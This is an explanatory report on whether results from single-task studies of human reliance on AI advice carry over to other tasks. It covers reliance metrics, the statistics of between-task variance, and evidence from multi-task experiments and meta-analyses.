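# Do findings about reliance on AI carry over from one task to another? The limits of single-task user studies

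## What a reliance study measures and what it would mean for the result to transfer

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to take it. Some lenders, recruiters, clinicians and judges already work this way. The arrangement helps only if people take the good recommendations and refuse the bad ones, and researchers run experiments to find out when they do. Reliance means following an AI system's advice in a decision. Trust is an attitude toward the system, and it predicts behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. This report therefore uses "reliance" only for what people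 did, not for their own ratings of it.

Most of these experiments use a single kind of decision. Participants judge used-car prices, pick out fake hotel reviews, or predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and the researchers then draw conclusions about AI-assisted decisions in general. What we can conclude about one task from a result on another depends on what the researchers measured and which part of the result they expect to carry over.

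### A standard experiment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran a fairly typical reliance study. They recruited 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars and showed each of them 16 real listings with photographs, technical details and the asking price. Participants had to judge whether each car was reasonably priced or overpriced. They could see the verdict of an AI model, GPT-5.1, next to each listing. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

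The experiment varied what people saw, a deliberate change that researchers call an intervention. One group got only the AI's overall verdict. Other groups also got a short written explanation, two extra verdicts (one based on the photographs alone, one on the specifications alone), or both. Because the study assigned people to groups at random, a difference in behaviour between the groups is evidence about the effect of the display.

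In that design, people see the advice before they commit to an answer. Many experimenters instead ask for a first answer, show the advice, and then let the participant revise. Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann (2024) coded 55 reliance experiments in *For Those About to Rely* and found the two designs about equally common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured how well people distinguish good advice from bad, and 20 of those studies collected a first answer.

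The extra step is needed because a participant who ends up with the AI's answer may have been persuaded, or may have thought the same all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. Their "relative AI reliance" is the rate at which participants switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. "Relative self-reliance" is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

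They tested this with 199 people who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's answer raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a borderline statistically significant difference, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% and 69%). Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object to the extra step because many real decisions contain no separate first answer and because people may cling to a guess once they have made it.

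### What 100 decisions can hide

When a person doesn't give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, a two-option decision has four possible outcomes, because the AI can be right or wrong and the person can follow or reject its advice. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both. The first two columns of numbers below come from Mishra and colleagues, rounded to whole decisions. The last column is invented for comparison.

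| Out of 100 decisions | Overall verdict only | Extra verdicts and explanations | Invented group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person follows | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| AI right, person rejects | 24 | 17 | 15 |
| AI wrong, person follows | 14 | 16 | 23 |
| AI wrong, person rejects | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 67% | 62% |
| Advice followed | 65% | 74% | 83% |
| Overreliance rate | 56% | 64% | 92% |
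| Underreliance rate | 32% | 23% | 20% |

Accuracy adds the two outcomes that end in a correct decision, so in the first column it is 51 + 11 = 62. The overreliance rate divides wrong advice followed by all wrong advice, 14 out of 25, and the underreliance rate divides right advice rejected by all right advice, 24 out of 75. (Some papers divide by all decisions, which would turn the 56% into 14%. Two published rates can differ for this reason alone.)

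The first group and the invented one both get 62 decisions right, but the invented group accepts nearly all of the AI's advice and catches only 2 of its 25 errors, while the first group catches 11. A study that reported only accuracy would make the two groups look equal. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that when an AI is right 70% of the time, people can reach a final accuracy of 70% while following anywhere from 40% to 100% of its advice.

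Accuracy also obscures how the two real groups differ. People who saw the richest display were five points more accurate than those who saw the plainest, because they followed the AI's advice more often and the AI was right three times out of four. They followed both right and wrong advice more often, almost as if they had simply agreed with the AI more across the board, so the gain is little evidence of better judgment.

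A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, better than any group in the experiment, yet would have had an overreliance rate of 100%. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection to the usual definitions. A team that does worse than its AI seems to rely on it too little, yet researchers often attribute the loss to people accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of siding with the AI when the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and compare this with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would do with the same information. They can then separate the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used law-school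 admission questions, and found that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but that nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

So the overreliance rate is best read as a count of outcomes, which doesn't establish whether the person's general policy toward the AI was bad. The count is still useful because most of the literature reports it or something close to it, but anyone who claims that "overreliance" carries over to a new task has to specify which quantity they mean.

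### Domain, task and item

A domain is the subject area of a decision, such as medicine, lending or criminal justice. A task is a specific kind of decision within a domain, with its own inputs, options and conditions. An item is a single case, such as one car listing or one X-ray. A task characteristic is a property that tasks in different domains can share, such as the time allowed, the number of cues or the stakes.

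Suppose a radiologist has one minute to decide whether an emergency head scan shows a bleed. An oncologist has a week to choose a treatment based on a thick patient file, and a loan officer has a week to judge a business loan based on a thick company file. The radiologist and the oncologist both work in medicine, but the oncologist's task is much closer to the loan officer's in the time allowed and the amount of material to read.

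Researchers can also vary the time available for a decision while holding everything else fixed, but they cannot do this with its domain. If half of a group of radiologists gets one minute and the other half gets ten, any difference in reliance is due to the time. Switching a decision from medicine to lending changes many other things as well, so if a medical study and a lending study disagree, researchers cannot tell from the domains alone which of those differences was responsible.

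Tasks can differ even when the domain and the items stay the same. Fogliato and colleagues, whose data Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, showed participants profiles of defendants and asked for both the probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. The probabilities did not correspond neatly to the yes-or-no answers. When both were scored on a common scale, participants did better at giving probabilities, and their final answers beat their answers without the AI only on that task.

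Items also vary a good deal. In the car experiment, differences between listings accounted for far more of the variation in correct answers than differences between participants, which the statistical model put at practically zero. Part of the variation between listings must reflect whether the AI was right about each one, but the same people might still have scored rather differently on 16 other cars.

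### Two ways for a result to hold elsewhere

External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for other people, settings, tasks or times. An artificial feature of a study limits its external validity only if changing that feature would change the effect. The car experiment is artificial in many ways, most of which may be harmless. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, made everyone look at each listing for at least 20 seconds. That detail matters a great deal if extra verdicts sway people only when they have time to read them, but can otherwise be ignored.

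Generalising to a population means making a claim about a whole class of tasks, for example that explanations raise accuracy on average across two-option decisions with AI advice. Such a claim can be true even if explanations lower accuracy on many of those tasks. Supporting it also requires some idea of how much the effect varies between tasks, which a study of one task cannot provide. Transporting a result means applying it to one named target, such as the mortgage desk of a particular bank. The average over all tasks is of limited help here, because the result at the mortgage desk depends on how the desk differs from the original study and whether those differences change the effect.

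Sometimes the difference is known and the correction is arithmetic. Write *p* for the share of cases on which the AI is right, *u* for the underreliance rate and *o* for the overreliance rate. Then

accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

In the car experiment, the richest display raised the rate of following right advice by 9.6 percentage points over the plainest and lowered the rate of rejecting wrong advice by 8.4 points. With *p* at 75%, accuracy rises by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4, or 5.1 points. If people at the new site react to the display in the same way but the AI there is right 90% of the time, the gain becomes 7.8 points. If the AI is right only half the time, as it was on the hotel reviews that Schemmer and colleagues showed their participants, the gain shrinks to 0.6 points, even though people's reactions to the display haven't changed.

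The supposition is weak because people tend to rely more on a system that performs well and to disregard one that does not, so *u* and *o* would probably change with *p*. For most other differences between tasks, there is no formula, and we can only guess whether they matter.

### Four things that can transfer

"The result transfers" can mean at least four things. The level of reliance may carry over, so that people follow the advice about as often in the new task. The direction of an intervention's effect may carry over, or its size, or the ranking of several interventions. If every effect keeps its exact size, the directions and the ranking carry over too, but an effect can keep its direction and still shrink, as when an intervention adds eight points in one task and only one in the next. The ranking can also change while every intervention still helps. For example, two interventions that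 add eight and four points in one task may add two and three in another, which changes which one is the better choice.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) applies the same measures to two earlier experiments, one on judging art and one on dermatology. Participants in each made 24 judgments, and the AI was wrong on five of them. On those five, participants in both experiments were about 51% correct before they saw the advice. After they saw it, accuracy fell in both experiments, but more in art (by 17 points, to 34%) than in dermatology (by 7 points, to 44%). Relative AI reliance differed even more, at 31% in art and 10% in dermatology.

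This comparison supports only limited conclusions. Wrong advice can rarely make anyone more accurate, so the effect was almost certain to have the same direction in both tasks. The participants also differed. The art group were non-experts with an average age of 30, while the dermatology group had on average more than 15 years of experience in the field. The gap could therefore come from the task, the people or both, which is why Liu calls it a descriptive difference.

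Levels can also differ across tasks while an effect stays the same. Liu reanalysed a trip-planning experiment with six versions of the task that differed in complexity and in the kind of uncertainty involved. After wrong advice, the share of correct answers ranged from 21% in one version to 72% in another. But the share had varied nearly as much before the advice, and on average it fell by less than two percentage points. Someone who looked only at the final answers would mistakenly conclude that wrong advice does far more damage in some versions than in others.

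Rankings also depend on the measure. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples were better than explanations based on highlighted features at getting people to adopt right advice, but worse than no explanation at helping them resist wrong advice. Which style is better depends on which mistake does more harm, and that can change from one task to the next even if people behave the same way. In the fake-review task, Lai and Tan compared five ways of presenting the AI's verdict and found that people were least accurate with the verdict alone and most accurate when they were also told the AI's accuracy. A designer choosing between displays for another task would need only the order of the five to carry over. A hospital weighing the cost of a new display would need the size of the gain to carry over, and a manager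 who wants to know how many decisions staff will overturn would need the level of reliance to do so.

Few studies directly test whether a finding transfers. Bansal and colleagues compared the same explanation styles on two tasks, the law-school questions and judging the sentiment of texts, and found that the explanations brought no detectable improvement in either. The finding held across both tasks, but two null results are weaker evidence than two matching effects would be, since each experiment could have missed a small effect. Of the 55 experiments that Schaschek and colleagues coded, only seven varied anything about the task.

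## Why one task cannot show a general effect: the statistical argument and its critics

A researcher who tests a new display on hotel reviews can use the data to calculate how much the result might have differed with other participants, but not with X-rays or loan applications. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued that researchers routinely ignore variation between tasks like these, and that many general claims in psychology have far less statistical support than they seem to. Yarkoni was not writing about AI, but single-task reliance studies are a clear example of the practice.

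"Explanations increase overreliance" is a claim about a large class of tasks, perhaps every task in which an AI system advises and a person decides. But a statistical model supports generalisation only over the things it allows to vary by chance, and in the usual analysis these are the participants alone. Leaving the task out is mathematically the same as assuming that the effect would be identical in any other task, and Yarkoni argues that this assumption is nearly always false. If this argument is right, the margin of error in the results section is correct for a claim about hotel reviews but too small for a claim about explanations in general.

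Researchers can avoid this problem by claiming less. Yarkoni recommends titles that describe what the researchers manipulated and measured, and endorses a proposal by Simons and colleagues that authors state the limits within which they expect a finding to hold. One task is enough to support the claim that highlighting words made people somewhat readier to accept correct advice about hotel reviews. But few people outside the hotel trade would be interested in such a narrow claim, which is presumably why so many conclusions are broader.

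### Fixed and random factors

In the Stroop task, people see colour words printed in coloured ink and respond more slowly when the word and the ink disagree. Suppose 20 people complete 200 trials each. An analyst who treats the 4,000 response times as interchangeable gets a very precise estimate of the slowdown, because the model leaves out differences in how fast people are and how easily they are confused. Yarkoni simulated 20 such experiments, each with 20 new people from the same population. When the data were analysed this way, the 95% interval from any one experiment excluded most of the other experiments' estimates. The intervals became suitably wide once the model allowed average speed and the Stroop effect to vary from person to person.

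That change makes participants a random factor, meaning a variable whose tested levels the researcher treats as a sample from a larger population. A fixed factor is one whose levels must stay the same for the research question to stay the same. To tell them apart, Yarkoni imagines repeating the study. New participants would leave the question intact, but a new intervention would turn it into a different question. (Economists use "fixed effects" in another sense, and Andrew Gelman, in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, advises Yarkoni to avoid both terms for that reason.)

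By this test, whether the task is fixed or random depends on the claim. If the claim is about hotel reviews, the task is fixed and the usual analysis is fine in this respect. But for a claim about explanations in general, the study could just as well have used X-rays, so the task is random and the analysis should treat it that way.

### The same error with items

Language researchers encountered a smaller version of this problem decades ago. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates it with a brain region that responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The difference may come from one or two unusual words, though most researchers would report that the region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. If every participant sees the same six words, adding participants only makes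 the estimate for those words more precise.

Westfall and colleagues reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and found 63 in which the items should have been treated as a random factor. They knew of no brain-imaging experiment in which both participants and items had been treated this way. They also simulated experiments in which responses varied moderately from item to item, and compared the usual analysis with a corrected one. The correction reduced the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 items, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 items. The usual analysis is appropriate, however, if every participant gets a different set of items.

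Reliance experiments are less exposed to this problem than the comparison of nouns and verbs, because participants in every group usually judge the same items. A car listing that is hard to judge is hard for everyone, so its difficulty cancels out when we compare the groups. The large differences between listings in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues are therefore not a problem in themselves. But variation in the effect doesn't cancel out. An explanation might help people notice the AI's mistake on one listing and make a mistake on another more convincing, so the measured effect would depend on which listings the researchers happened to pick.

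Tasks work the same way: what matters for a general claim is variation in the effect, not in the level of reliance.

### The arithmetic for tasks

Write μ for the average effect of an intervention over all the tasks that a claim covers, and *u*ₖ for the amount by which task *k* departs from that average. Then

effect in task *k* = μ + *u*ₖ,

where the departures average out to zero and have variance τ², the between-task variance.

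Now suppose an experiment on one task has two groups, or arms, of *n* people each, and that outcomes within an arm have standard deviation σ. The average of one arm has a sampling variance of σ²/*n*, and the difference between two independent averages has twice that, 2σ²/*n*. This is the uncertainty about the effect in the task at hand. As an estimate of μ, the result is also off by *u*ₖ, which adds τ². If the researchers average over *K* independently drawn tasks, each with its own participants, they divide the total by *K*:

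variance of the estimated μ = (τ² + 2σ²/*n*)/*K*.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Recruiting more people per arm shrinks 2σ²/*n* but not the contribution of τ², which only more tasks can reduce.

Consider the invented values σ = 1, μ = 0.2 and τ = 0.3. If one unit stands for 20 percentage points of overreliance, the intervention changes overreliance by 4 points on average, and its true effect varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 6 points. In the table below, the nominal standard error is the one an analyst would get by treating the tasks as fixed. The last column gives the chance that this analyst would find a statistically significant effect, in either direction, if the average effect μ were zero.

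| Design | People in total | Nominal standard error | Standard error for the general claim | False alarms about μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 200 per arm | 400 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 54% |
| 1 task, 2,000 per arm | 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 84% |
| 10 tasks, 20 per arm in each | 400 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 16% |
| 10 tasks, 200 per arm in each | 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 54% |

Recruiting ten times as many participants for a single task barely improves the estimate of μ and makes false alarms more common, because the larger study measures the peculiarity of its one task very precisely and the analyst then attributes that peculiarity to the intervention in general. Spreading the original 400 people over ten tasks cuts the standard error by more than half. But false alarms are as frequent in the bottom row as in the top one, so covering several tasks isn't enough if the analysis ignores the differences between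 them.

Most of these false alarms are perfectly good findings about the task in question. They are false only as evidence about the average.

In this example the true effects have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so if they follow a normal distribution, the effect would be negative in about a quarter of new tasks. Suppose two laboratories each test the intervention on a different task with 2,000 people per arm. The chance that they report significant effects with opposite signs is about one in four, even if neither makes a mistake. Yarkoni describes how literatures can similarly fill up with "mixed results" when each study uses a different small set of items.

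The size of this problem depends on τ. If τ were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the standard error for the general claim, from a single task with 200 people per arm, would be 0.11 instead of the nominal 0.10, and the effect would almost never reverse. Yarkoni accepts that the importance of unmodelled factors varies widely between research areas, and that nobody needs to model what participants ate for breakfast three days earlier. The argument therefore shows only that we cannot judge from the reported margin of error whether a particular single-task finding generalises.

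### Why one task gives no estimate of τ

A single-task study cannot measure τ, so researchers cannot widen the margin of error to account for it. The study's result is the sum μ + *u*₁ + sampling error. They can estimate the likely size of the sampling error from the spread among participants, but they cannot separate μ from *u*₁, however many participants they add. A measured effect of 0.3 could mean that the average effect is 0.3 and the task is typical, that the average is zero and the task is unusually favourable, or that the average is 0.6 and the task is unfavourable.

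A second task makes it possible to estimate τ, the standard deviation of the effect across tasks, but the estimate is hardly useful. Even with negligible sampling error, a 95% interval for τ based on two tasks runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the observed standard deviation. Ten tasks narrow this to about 0.7 to 1.8 times.

Yarkoni shows how this ignorance can lead to error, using a large replication project by Alogna and colleagues. More than 2,000 people at 31 sites watched a video of a crime. Some then described the perpetrator, while others named countries and capitals. Those who had given a description were worse at picking the perpetrator out of a lineup, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Alogna and colleagues concluded that the effect was robust, although every site had used the same video and lineup.

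The data therefore contain no information about how the effect varies between videos, so Yarkoni ran the model with assumed values for that variation. When he assumed less variation than the data showed between sites, an assumption that is hard to dismiss, the 95% interval already included negative effects. When he assumed as much variation as was left over between individuals within a site, which looks extreme, the interval ran from −0.8 to 0.91, almost the full range of possible values.

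A timing error in the project also produced some evidence that small changes in procedure matter. Because of the error, the sites ran two versions of the experiment, and the effect was markedly stronger when the describing or naming task came 20 minutes after the video than when it came immediately after.

### Nobody draws tasks at random

Treating a factor as random means treating its levels as a sample from a population, but researchers do not sample tasks from a population. They tend to pick tasks with public data, known correct answers and no need for training. Ten tasks chosen this way may resemble each other more than they resemble radiology or lending. If their average effect differs from that of the wider class by 0.15, treating task as a random factor would make the result look more reliable than it is. The typical error of the ten-task study with 20 people per arm would rise from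 0.14 to about 0.20, and adding more tasks of the same sort would never bring it below 0.15.

Yarkoni responds to the objection that a study's tasks are not a random sample by arguing that no factor is ever strictly fixed or strictly random, so researchers are choosing between two idealisations. The same objection applies to participants, since volunteers from an online panel are not a random sample of the people who make decisions with AI, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should ignore differences between participants. The objection seriously weakens the claim that a multi-task study gives an accurate margin of error for "AI-assisted decisions". But it is no defence of single-task studies, which have the same selection problem and cannot measure variation between tasks.

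Gelman suggests that it is more useful to treat *u*ₖ, a study's departure from the average effect, as partly predictable, because the effect can depend on the study's conditions and participants. If an intervention works better when people have more time, for instance, the model should include the time allowed, and τ² then covers only the variation that remains unexplained. Gelman recommends this approach even with data from a single experiment.

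### Generality through attempted refutation

Daniel Lakens, who reviewed Yarkoni's paper for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, rejects its starting point. In his view, which draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, researchers propose a general claim first, derive a prediction from it and run an experiment that could prove it wrong, rather than inferring the claim from a handful of observations. A single task can provide such a test, and the claim survives until a test refutes it.

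Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, replied that this logic works only when predictions fail. If a theory implies a result that does not appear, the theory or an assumption behind the experiment is wrong. If the result does appear, the theory may still be false, because other theories could imply the same result. A successful prediction supports a theory only if the result would have been unlikely were the theory false. To judge that, we need to know which population the p-value refers to, which was the original problem.

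With the invented numbers, a study of one task with 200 people per arm tests the prediction that an intervention will have a significant positive effect. The prediction succeeds about half the time if the average effect across tasks is 0.2 and 27% of the time if it is zero, so a success raises the odds of the general claim less than twofold. With ten tasks, 20 people per arm on each and the correct standard error, the figures are 31% and 2.5%. A success then raises the odds about twelvefold, which makes the ten-task study the tougher test by Popper's own standard.

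Lakens partly agrees. He regards showing that a finding generalises as one way to make a test severe, meaning likely to expose a false claim. He adds that a prediction can be risky without being numerically precise, for example when a theory implies that an effect will appear only under very specific conditions. Yarkoni accepts this in principle but doubts that it often works in fields such as social psychology. Six independent predictions about the direction of an effect would all come true by luck only once in 64 times, but if participants have guessed what the experimenter hopes to find, all six may come true for that reason.

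Lakens's position holds only for universal claims, which a single task can refute. One precise experiment in which explanations increase overreliance refutes the claim that they always reduce it, at least if the experiment used the kind of explanations the claim was about. A single-task study can't refute a claim about the average effect across tasks.

### Testing a mechanism

The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *In defense of external invalidity* (1983) that many experimenters never intended to generalise their results to real life. They test whether people behave in the laboratory as a theory predicts, or show that something can happen even if it rarely does. An artificial setting is not a defect in such a study and may even be an advantage.

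Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, uses the example of a wet road to explain why an experiment that closely imitates a phenomenon may be poor at separating two explanations of it. Suppose the road is wet either because it has rained or because someone has washed it. A wet street in the next town closely resembles the road, but street cleaning could account for it too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, yet they are much better evidence of rain.

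Chow's example from psychology is an experiment by Sternberg, in which people memorised one, two or four digits and then judged whether a new digit was among them. If people check all the remembered digits at once, response times should not depend on how many digits there are. If they check one digit at a time and stop at a match, response times should rise with the number of digits, but half as steeply for "yes" answers as for "no" answers. If they always check the whole list one digit at a time, the rise should be equally steep for both answers. The experiment can distinguish between these theories even though hardly anyone needs to memorise digits this way.

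Suppose a reliance study tests the theory that people accept wrong advice mainly because checking it takes too much effort. Explanations should then reduce overreliance when they make checking quicker, but not otherwise. Arithmetic puzzles might test this better than X-rays, because the experimenter can control how long a check takes. If the prediction failed, that would count against the theory even though the study had not sampled a range of tasks. If it held, the result would support the theory for the puzzles, but would not show how much the effort of checking contributes to a radiologist's errors.

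Many reliance experiments have a different purpose. Chow contrasts theory-testing with agricultural trials, in which researchers test the fertiliser that farmers might use and so must consider whether the soil is typical. An experiment that compares displays a designer might install is closer to the fertiliser trial. Inbar, in *Unjustified generalization*, similarly argues that social psychologists can settle for showing that something can happen if that is the interesting part, but that they are often motivated by a real-world problem. Inbar's example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. The effects seem to be smaller in studies that more closely resemble high-stakes testing.

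Claims about what can happen may also be too easy to establish. Yarkoni points out that, given limited memory and imperfect recall, describing a face must sometimes make it harder to recognise and sometimes easier, so nobody needs an experiment to show that verbal overshadowing exists. In the invented example above, "the intervention can reduce overreliance" and "the intervention can increase overreliance" are both true. Such a finding is informative mainly when it contradicts a serious theory, and it also needs adequate data. Gelman notes that we learn almost nothing about a die from getting three sixes in ten rolls, let alone about dice in general.

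In *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories*, Donkin, Szollosi and Bramley (2021) criticise the proposed remedy of testing effects in more contexts. They argue that generalisation comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that repeated observation is an especially poor guide in psychology because people behave differently as their knowledge changes. Results from ten tasks tested this year might indeed be a poor guide to how people will treat AI advice once they have more experience with it. But this does not justify generalising from one task, because a theory of reliance would have to specify which features of a task change people's response to advice, and researchers would have to vary those features to test it.

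## Evidence that effects differ between tasks

Running the same experiment on several tasks is the most direct way to measure how much an effect varies between them, but few studies do this. Much more evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool hundreds of experiments on different tasks. In those experiments, however, the participants and the AI systems usually change along with the task.

### The same experiment on different tasks

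Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, used the same study design for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images into ten types of scene, and telling ten species of bird apart. They randomly assigned 225 crowd workers to one task and one of three conditions. Participants worked without AI, with an AI's advice, or with the advice plus occasional notes on how often the AI was right about that type of item.

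In every task, the researchers scripted the AI to answer 22 of the 30 items (73%) correctly. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 items from two difficult groups, such as very short reviews or look-alike woodpeckers. The notes appeared only on those 10 items.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
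| Satellite images | 73% | about 90% | no significant change |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Human augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone, and human-AI synergy means that they also do better than the AI alone. The review task therefore showed augmentation without synergy, the bird task showed both, and the satellite image task showed no detectable gain.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the exact percentages for people on the reviews and birds, and describes the last column only as the human-AI system. The improvements of 14 and 9 points match the condition with notes, for which Cabrera and colleagues report confidence intervals centred on 14 and 8 points. Advice without notes did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

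The source of the gains also differed between tasks. AI advice raised accuracy on the 20 ordinary items in every task, by about 14 points on the reviews but only 5 on the satellite images. The notes made no detectable difference on the ten difficult reviews. This is odd, because a review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who learns that the AI is right on only 20% of these reviews can pick the opposite answer. A participant who did this and followed the AI on the other reviews would have got 26 of 30 right. On the birds, people could tell two woodpecker species apart without help, did worse when they saw the AI's advice, and recovered when they also saw the notes. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends partly on whether people can correct an error once they know about it.

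These comparisons are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. Chance could easily produce the difference between a 14-point and an 8-point improvement, so the study is weak evidence that the notes helped more on one task than the other. The tasks differed more clearly in how well people did without AI, and this unaided performance largely determined whether people with AI could beat the AI alone.

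Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared types of explanation across two tasks. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. Each participant made 32 predictions, answering once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Some saw no explanation. Others saw which features most affected the model's predictions overall, how much each feature had contributed to the current prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual (a change to the case that would have reversed the prediction).

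The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it more when trust was warranted. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, showing each feature's contribution achieved more of them, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people calibrate their trust.

Wang and Yin attribute the difference to expertise, since 83% of participants in a pilot study reported knowing more about reoffending than about the other task's subject. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in their features, difficulty and moral weight, and comparing only two tasks can't show which of these differences is responsible. A follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that feature contributions remained useful on the more familiar kind of task even when the model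 was complex. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one simple model, but this doesn't show that familiarity is the cause.

Explanations may also add little in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging sentiment in texts. It estimates that people who used the explanations well, to get more information from the text itself, could improve on the AI's prediction alone by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other. In the deception task, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The two tasks differed substantially in how much explanations added to what people could do without them, which helps explain why the original studies reached different results.

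Other effects go in the same direction on different tasks. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave laypeople science questions with two possible answers and gave doctors patient cases with four possible diagnoses. Participants learned the correct answer after each decision and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust fell below 5, the AI added an argument for its next answer. In a separate experiment, it added reasons for doubt when trust rose above 8. On both tasks, the supporting arguments reduced underreliance and the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance. In these low-trust and high-trust cases, participants' accuracy after an initial disagreement with the AI improved by 8% to 20%.

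One way of using these explanations helped in both tasks, but showing the supporting argument every time lowered the doctors' accuracy and brought no comparable improvement on the science questions. Whether the effect of explanations carries over from one task to another therefore depends on how narrowly we define the intervention.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Meta-analysts put results from different experiments on a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a normal distribution, a *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

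The first version of Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper was much closer to a single-task study. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, it combined a review of 25 papers with new experiments in which people wrote web pages with the language model GPT-3. The editor asked them to repeat the experiments on other tasks. Instead, they dropped their own experiments and expanded the review to 74 papers, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

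On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). This second comparison, called synergy, averaged −0.27 for decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks, such as producing text or images. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, although the creation estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks often combine a part that needs human insight with routine work that an AI can take over. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision.

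Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). AI agents search for new papers, decide which qualify and extract the numbers. Another agent, built on a different company's model, checked the effect sizes from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis.

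| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Average augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Average synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Data on synergy | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 171 effect sizes, 54 experiments |
| I² for augmentation | 93.8% | 92.9% |
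| I² for synergy | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| Explanations | no significant difference | greater augmentation |
| Dividing the work between person and AI | no significant difference | greater augmentation and synergy |

The synergy estimate for generative AI uses fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not measure how well the AI performed alone. The experiments that did may differ from the rest in other ways.

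### What I² does and does not measure

I² is the percentage of the variation between effect sizes that does not come from sampling error. Even if every experiment had measured the same true effect, the results would have varied a little because each used a limited number of people. An I² of 93% means that sampling error accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The hundreds of experiments therefore did not all measure the same true effect of AI assistance.

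But a high I² doesn't tell us how large the differences are. Write *h*² for the variance of the true effects across experiments, whatever its cause, and *v* for the typical sampling variance. Then

I² = *h*²/(*h*² + *v*).

Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 20 people per arm, *v* is about 0.1 and I² is 47%. I² rises to 90% with 200 people per arm and to 99% with 2,000, although the true effects vary just as much. An I² of 94% would imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 if the typical experiment had 50 people per arm, but only 0.25 if it had 500.

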